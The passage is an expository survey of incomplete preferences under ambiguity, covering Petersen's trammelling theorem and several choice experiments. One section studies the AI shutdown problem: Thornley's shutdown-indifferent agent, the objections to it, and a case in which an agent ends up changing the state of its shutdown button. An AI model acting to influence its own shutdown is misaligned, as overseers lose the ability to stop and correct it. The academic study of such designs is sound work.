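Petersen also asks whether the rule gradually removes the agent's freedom to choose between incomparable options, an effect called *trammelling*. Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows its possible choices in advance, since all the acceptable plans were acceptable at the start. The agent also keeps its freedom if new choices arise unexpectedly but lead to the same final outcomes. If new outcomes appear, its freedom can shrink, but only up to a limit. If the outcomes are divided into classes so that the agent can compare any two within a class and none across classes, it always remains free to choose among the best outcomes of the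 different classes.

This limit does not protect people with several priors, because it requires that if a is comparable with b, and b with c, then a is comparable with c. Under the unanimity rule with the prior set C, a sure 3.5 beats f and is comparable with g, but f and g are incomparable, so the acts do not fall into separate classes. Someone who keeps f through a series of unexpected offers of 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.3 must afterwards treat f as worth at least 3.3.

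The result grew out of a problem in AI safety. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed in 2023 that an AI agent might accept being shut down if it had no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times. Such an agent would have no reason to spend resources on causing or preventing its shutdown, but it could still prefer better results to worse ones for any given shutdown time. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that agents with incomplete preferences would follow plans worse by their own standards, so capable agents would have reason to complete their preferences. Petersen's theorem is a rebuttal to the claim about inferior plans.

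Wentworth replied that the theorem addresses the wrong question, because someone worried about shutdown cares what the agent does, not which other plans it would have found acceptable. If the agent settles on a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete, the trammelling has still happened, but all at once. Petersen answered that the agent's attitude at the start is what matters, because an agent with no preference between two outcomes has no reason to shift probability from one to the other.

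Another critic made the point with a case like this one. An agent holds g and can keep it, or swap it for f and later swap f for g⁺. Petersen's rule forbids keeping g, because g⁺ is better, so the agent must take f even though f and g are incomparable. This is sensible for a bettor. But if f is a situation where someone has pressed the button, and g and g⁺ are situations where nobody has, then the agent has acted to change the button's state. Petersen replied that the agent may still end with either f or g⁺, and that Thornley's proposal contains further requirements meant to prevent interference, but had not yet worked out formally how an agent that meets all those requirements would behave under the rule.

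## What choice experiments show

Someone who has to choose between f and g picks one even if they cannot rank them, so an experiment that records only the pick cannot show whether their preferences are complete. Evidence of incompleteness must be indirect. A person who cannot rank two options may postpone the choice, leave it to a coin, keep what they already have, or still hesitate after one option improves slightly. Each of these behaviors has other explanations. In a 2006 experiment, Danan and Ziegelmeyer found that people postponed choices between gambles and sure amounts to a later session even when waiting cost them a little, and interpreted this as indecision. But people may also wait because they expect to learn something or like to keep their options open.

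A convincing test therefore needs a pattern of choices that no complete and transitive ranking could produce.

### Leaving the choice to a coin

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, built such a test with two urns and a €15 prize. Urn A held 100 red and black balls in a known proportion, which changed five balls at a time from all red to all black over 21 decisions. Urn B held 100 balls in an unknown proportion, which a colleague outside the experiment had chosen and sealed. In each decision, subjects could bet on their chosen colour from either urn, or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns" and have a fair random device pick the urn.

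Someone with a single prior should tick the indifference option at most once, where urn A's winning chance equals their probability for urn B. Someone who uses the maxmin or alpha-maxmin rule should also tick it at most once, because these rules give urn B one exact value. Someone who follows the unanimity rule and whose priors put urn B's winning chance between 0.33 and 0.47 cannot rank it against urns with a chance of 0.35, 0.40 or 0.45, and may leave all three choices to the device.

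Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of their 55 participants for choosing a plainly inferior option in the first or last decision, though including them gave similar results. Of the other 35, 23 per cent never ticked the indifference option, 29 per cent ticked it once and 48 per cent ticked it at least twice. Most of those who ticked it repeatedly did so in consecutive decisions, as people with a range of priors would.

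Perhaps these subjects treated similar chances as equal, like the coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar. To check, Cettolin and Riedl replaced urn B with a sure €7.50 for a new group, and 90 per cent of that group ticked the option at most once. For a third group, they raised urn B's prize to €20. If utility is proportional to money, the range from 0.33 to 0.47 implies that the undecided zone should move up to between 0.44 and 0.63. Subjects did tick the option at higher chances than before, and about 60 per cent ticked it at least twice.

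Hedging is harder to exclude. Under variational preferences, which penalise implausible priors, a person can gain by mixing an uncertain act with a constant one. With the penalty used earlier, f is worth 1.7, but an even mixture of f and a sure 1.7 is worth 1.775. Mixing halves the harm from each unfavourable prior but leaves its penalty unchanged. For any sure amount between 1.55 and 1.85, this person prefers a coin toss between f and that amount to either option alone, even though their ranking is complete and transitive. Agranov and Ortoleva argue in *Ranges of Randomization* that people also like to randomise when they know the odds.

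Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore asked whether subjects would pay for the coin toss. Someone with a complete and transitive ranking can be indifferent between the urns at only one winning chance. If they choose the toss at several, they must strictly prefer it at all but one of them, and should pay something to keep it. Among the subjects who tossed repeatedly, about half behaved as incomplete preferences would predict, about a third as if they liked randomising, and the rest in a way that fitted both descriptions. Since roughly half of all participants tossed repeatedly, indifference and hedging do not explain the choices of about a quarter of all participants.

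The test would also classify a person who follows the some-prior rule as having incomplete preferences, even though that rule makes preferences complete. If the person's probabilities for urn B range from 0.33 to 0.47, they are indifferent between urn B and each known urn in that range, and a small fee does not change this. The test is therefore evidence against preferences that are both complete and transitive, but it does not show whether a subject is indifferent between the urns or unable to compare them.

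Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose measuring a gap in beliefs by the width of the range of known chances that a person cannot rank against a bet. With the prior set C, this range runs from 0.1 to 0.8 for a bet on the first state, so the measure is 0.7. They measure a gap in tastes separately, by the range of sure amounts that a person cannot rank against a gamble with known odds. A set of priors can produce only gaps in beliefs.

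### Admitting to not knowing

A more direct approach is to let people say that they cannot rank two options and give them a reason to answer honestly. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. For each pair, subjects could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or answer "I don't know". An algorithm used the answers to estimate each subject's tastes and chose a gamble for them from a pair they had not seen. It ignored pairs marked "I don't know", so subjects had a reason to give that answer when a guess might mislead it.

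About 39 per cent of subjects said at least once that they did not know, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. They seemed to distinguish this answer from a tie. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know. Subjects also tended to report ties when the gambles were similar and to say they did not know when the gambles were very different. This fits the unanimity rule, under which incomparable gambles f and g stay incomparable over a range of improvements to one of them.

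The source of the gaps fits the multiple-priors model less well. Of the subjects who were unsure of the probability of a verb, 43 per cent reported a gap, against 36 per cent of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new subjects the odds, 37 per cent still reported gaps. These gaps came largely from subjects' uncertainty about how much risk they wanted to bear. The theorems for the unanimity rule leave out this source, which seems to be the main one in the experiment.

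The same subjects also compared the same gambles without the option of a tie or "I don't know". Their forced choices contained many more violations of transitivity, and the ties and gaps they had reported accounted for about a third of these. In 14 per cent of the comparisons where they had stated a firm preference, they chose the other gamble when forced. Nielsen and Rigotti read such reversals as gaps in preference that people do not know they have, and find at least one in 95 per cent of subjects. The 95 per cent figure is weak evidence for this reading, because a person who errs at random in one comparison in seven will almost certainly err at least once in fifty comparisons. The reversals also clustered in the comparisons where other subjects most often said that they did not know, which is better evidence.

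*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and Tejiščák, 2022) compared people who could put off a choice with people who could not. Those who had to choose were less consistent, although there was some evidence that the difference shrank as they became familiar with the options. For most of the people who deferred, a transitive but incomplete ranking described their choices better than a complete one did.

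Indifference is also common. In Gerasimou's *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), 138 subjects could choose several goods at once from each of 50 menus. The paper reports that most came close to maximising a utility function, typically with more than three ties, so an experiment that treated every hesitation as a sign of incomplete preferences would misdescribe them.

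The choice of comparisons also affects how often subjects report gaps in their preferences. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs and wrote others as long sums, the share of subjects who reported a gap rose from 39 to 76 per cent.

### Ranges that a complete ranking cannot explain

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, used a single prize of 30 Canadian dollars to remove differences in taste. In each of twelve rounds, 218 students looked at two shapes and could bet on which was larger. For each shape, they stated the winning chance at which a lottery for the same prize would be as good as a bet on that shape. They could state a range instead of a number, and if the lottery's chance fell inside it, a coin flip decided between the lottery and the bet. They then chose one of the two bets or any random mixture of them.

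Suppose a student states a range of 0.45 to 0.55 for both shapes. When the lottery's chance of winning is 0.55, the student accepts an even mixture of the left bet and the lottery instead of the lottery alone, so a complete ranking must put that mixture at least as high as the lottery. The same holds for the right bet. Someone averse to uncertainty who finds two options at least as good as a third also finds any mixture of the two at least as good. So an even mixture of the two mixtures must be at least as good as the 0.55 lottery. But one of the two bets is sure to win, so tossing a coin between them wins with chance 0.5, and the whole mixture wins with chance 0.525. Anyone who wants the prize would rank that below the 0.55 lottery.

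In just over half of the rounds, the students answered as people with a single prior would. In 41 per cent of the rounds, they gave at least one range, which conflicts with the maxmin and alpha-maxmin rules. Of these rounds, 90 per cent also conflicted with a broad class that includes variational preferences, and 43 per cent (about a sixth of all rounds) conflicted with every complete ranking that is averse to uncertainty and meets a mild form of transitivity.

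The unanimity rule did better, even though it makes much stronger assumptions, including full independence. Under this rule, a student who puts the chance that the left shape is larger between 0.3 and 0.6 must put the chance that the right shape is larger between 0.4 and 0.7, so the four ends of the two ranges average exactly one half. In the rounds with a range, this average fell between 0.49 and 0.51 just over half of the time. Under variational preferences, the two upper ends cannot add up to more than 1, but in these rounds their sum averaged 1.26.

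People who follow minimax regret also mix, but only in the middle third of their prior range, because nearer the ends the bet or the lottery alone has a smaller worst-case regret than mixing. Under this rule, stated ranges therefore cannot be wider than a third of the probability scale. The students' ranges averaged about 27 percentage points, and 73 per cent of them broke the rule's limits.

Two pairs of shapes, one of squares and one of rectangles, with almost the same areas, show how a gap differs from a tie. Students picked the larger shape about equally often in both pairs (58 per cent of the time for squares and 55 per cent for rectangles), so their bets alone could not distinguish the two kinds of doubt. For the squares, where only one length matters, half of the answers put both chances at exactly 0.5. For the rectangles, where students have to trade width against height, only 18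 per cent did, and the share of answers with a range rose from 32 to 54 per cent.

Halevy and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test the unanimity rule, and they had to assume that people who cannot rank two bets randomise. Their test also does not rule out the some-prior rule, which is complete but not averse to uncertainty and so permits the range of 0.45 to 0.55 for both shapes.

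### Dividing a budget among three states

All these experiments let subjects avoid choosing. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv, Polisson and Quah instead study forced choices and measure how far these choices depart from each theory. Their data come from an experiment that Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. In each of 50 rounds, 154 subjects divided a budget among three assets, whose prices changed from round to round. Each asset paid one token in one of three states and nothing in the others. Subjects knew that the second state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two states.

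Ellsberg's pattern can appear here as a reluctance to bet on the states whose probabilities are unknown. Suppose the first asset is cheapest in one round and the third is cheapest in another, with the second priced in between. A subject who buys more of the second asset than of the others in both rounds acts as if the first state had a probability below one third in one round and the third state did in the other. These probabilities cannot both be below one third, since they add up to two thirds.

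Dembo and colleagues give each subject a score between 0 and 1 for each of several theories, which become stricter step by step. To find a score, they shrink all the budgets by the same proportion until the choices no longer contradict the theory. A score of 0.95 means that the subject wasted up to 5 per cent of each budget by the standards of that theory.

- The subject has some complete and transitive ranking and prefers more money to less.
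- The ranking also treats the two unknown states alike and respects the known probabilities. Rules with several priors, such as the maxmin, alpha-maxmin and smooth rules, all fit here.
- The ranking also respects a single prior that gives each state one third, but need not follow expected utility.
- The subject maximises expected utility under that prior.

One subject almost always bought equal amounts of the two uncertain assets, regardless of which was cheaper. They scored 0.94 for having a ranking at all, 0.93 for several priors and 0.66 for expected utility. Another subject spent the same sum on each asset every time, as someone with logarithmic utility would, and scored 0.99 or more on all three.

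Only 20 of the 154 subjects chose in a way that was perfectly consistent with some complete and transitive ranking, and none did so with expected utility. Most subjects' choices came close to fitting a ranking, and the median subject wasted 3.6 per cent of the budget through inconsistent choices. The table gives the share of subjects who scored above each of three thresholds for the stricter theories, with a separate row for the alpha-maxmin rule.

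| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ranking that fits several priors | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Alpha-maxmin rule | 71% | 40% | 16% |
| Any ranking that fits one prior | 66% | 45% | 22% |
| Expected utility, one prior | 54% | 29% | 14% |

The first row must have the highest score because its theory is the least restrictive. To test whether this extra freedom alone explained the higher scores, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random but scored the same as the real subjects under a single prior. Allowing several priors raised the real subjects' scores more than the simulated ones, so the real subjects departed from a single prior in the way that ambiguity produces. Letting a single prior give the two unknown states unequal probabilities did not improve its fit.

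### Known odds as a comparison

In a matching experiment, 168 other subjects made the same kind of choices knowing that each state had a probability of one third. Their scores for how well their choices fit a ranking and expected utility maximisation had almost the same distribution as the scores under uncertainty, so missing probabilities did not make people's choices noticeably less coherent.

A richer theory helped more when the odds were unknown. With known odds, replacing expected utility with any other ranking that respects the odds recovered only about a fifth as much of the budget as remained wasted. With unknown odds, replacing expected utility with several priors recovered about as much as remained wasted, and for 80 of the 154 subjects it recovered more. So for about half of the sample, attitudes to ambiguity explain more of the departure from expected utility than inconsistency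 does.

### How well the alpha-maxmin rule fits

In this experiment, the alpha-maxmin rule gives the known state a weight of one third and splits the other two thirds between the two unknown states. The unknown state with the lower payoff gets a share α of those two thirds, and the other gets the rest. At α = ½, the rule is the same as expected utility with equal probabilities. Dembo and colleagues tried every α for every subject without assuming a particular form of utility.

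The median subject's best α was slightly above ½, and nearly all subjects had a best α below 0.65. Average scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.65 when α was close to 0 or 1. So hardly anyone judged portfolios mainly by the worst case the evidence allowed, and the typical subject was only mildly averse to ambiguity.

This does not refute the maxmin rule, because choices alone cannot identify the weight and the prior set separately. The calculation lets each unknown state have any probability from 0 to two thirds. A person with weight α = 0.55 over that range makes exactly the same choices as someone who uses the maxmin rule and considers only probabilities from 0.30 to 0.37.

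No single rule fitted every subject best. The alpha-maxmin rule fitted 66 subjects better than a ranking based on one prior, the single prior fitted 69 better, and 19 scored the same on both. For over half of the subjects, the better of the two reduced the waste by more than 2.5 per cent of the budget compared with expected utility. Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth rule, but its score cannot exceed the score for several priors.

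### Pairs that clash and longer cycles

Experiments with three assets instead of two can distinguish two kinds of contradiction in a subject's choices. In the first, a subject buys portfolio x when y is affordable, and later buys y when x is affordable with money to spare. In the second, each pair of choices is consistent, but three or more choices form a cycle. Dembo and colleagues interpret the first as a failure of completeness and the second as a failure of transitivity.

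The median subject had 4 clashing pairs, and everyone who contradicted themselves had at least one. Only 25 subjects had a cycle that contained no clashing pair. For all but four subjects, shrinking the budgets enough to remove the clashing pairs also removed the longer cycles. The figures were similar when the odds were known. Dembo and colleagues conclude that both kinds of failure occur together, and they note that no one has yet tested a model that allows for both. Nakamura and Yanagita's panel rules are a candidate.

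A clash within a pair is weaker evidence of a gap than this reading suggests, because someone who follows the some-prior rule can rank every pair and still make choices that clash. Suppose there are two states, the first has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the person has 10 to spend and values money in proportion to its amount. When both assets cost 1, the person may spend everything on the first, which is best if its state has a probability of 0.6. When the first asset costs 0.99, the person may spend everything on the second, which is best if the first state has a probability of 0.4, even though the original portfolio would now cost only 9.90. The two choices clash although the person's ranking has no gaps, because the portfolios are tied in that ranking and a small saving does not break the tie.

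Mistakes and changes of mind also produce conflicting choices. Such conflicts are about as common with known odds as with unknown ones, so unknown odds cannot account for most of them.

### Whether the choices are reasonable

These experiments do not settle which completion a person ought to use. Neither the best-fitting α, slightly above ½, nor the 14 per cent of reversals is a reason to choose that way. Nielsen and Rigotti go further and argue that choices people are forced to make when unsure of their preference should not count as evidence of what is good for them. They also point out that the remedy depends on why the preference is incomplete. Someone who cannot choose an insurance policy because the risk of illness is unclear needs information, while someone who is unsure how much risk to bear will gain little from it.

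Experiments could still test whether a choice is subjectively rational in the sense of Gilboa and colleagues. An experimenter could show subjects two of their choices that clash, explain the clash and ask whether they want to change either. The arguments over hedging and over reversals after news depend on how people would answer.
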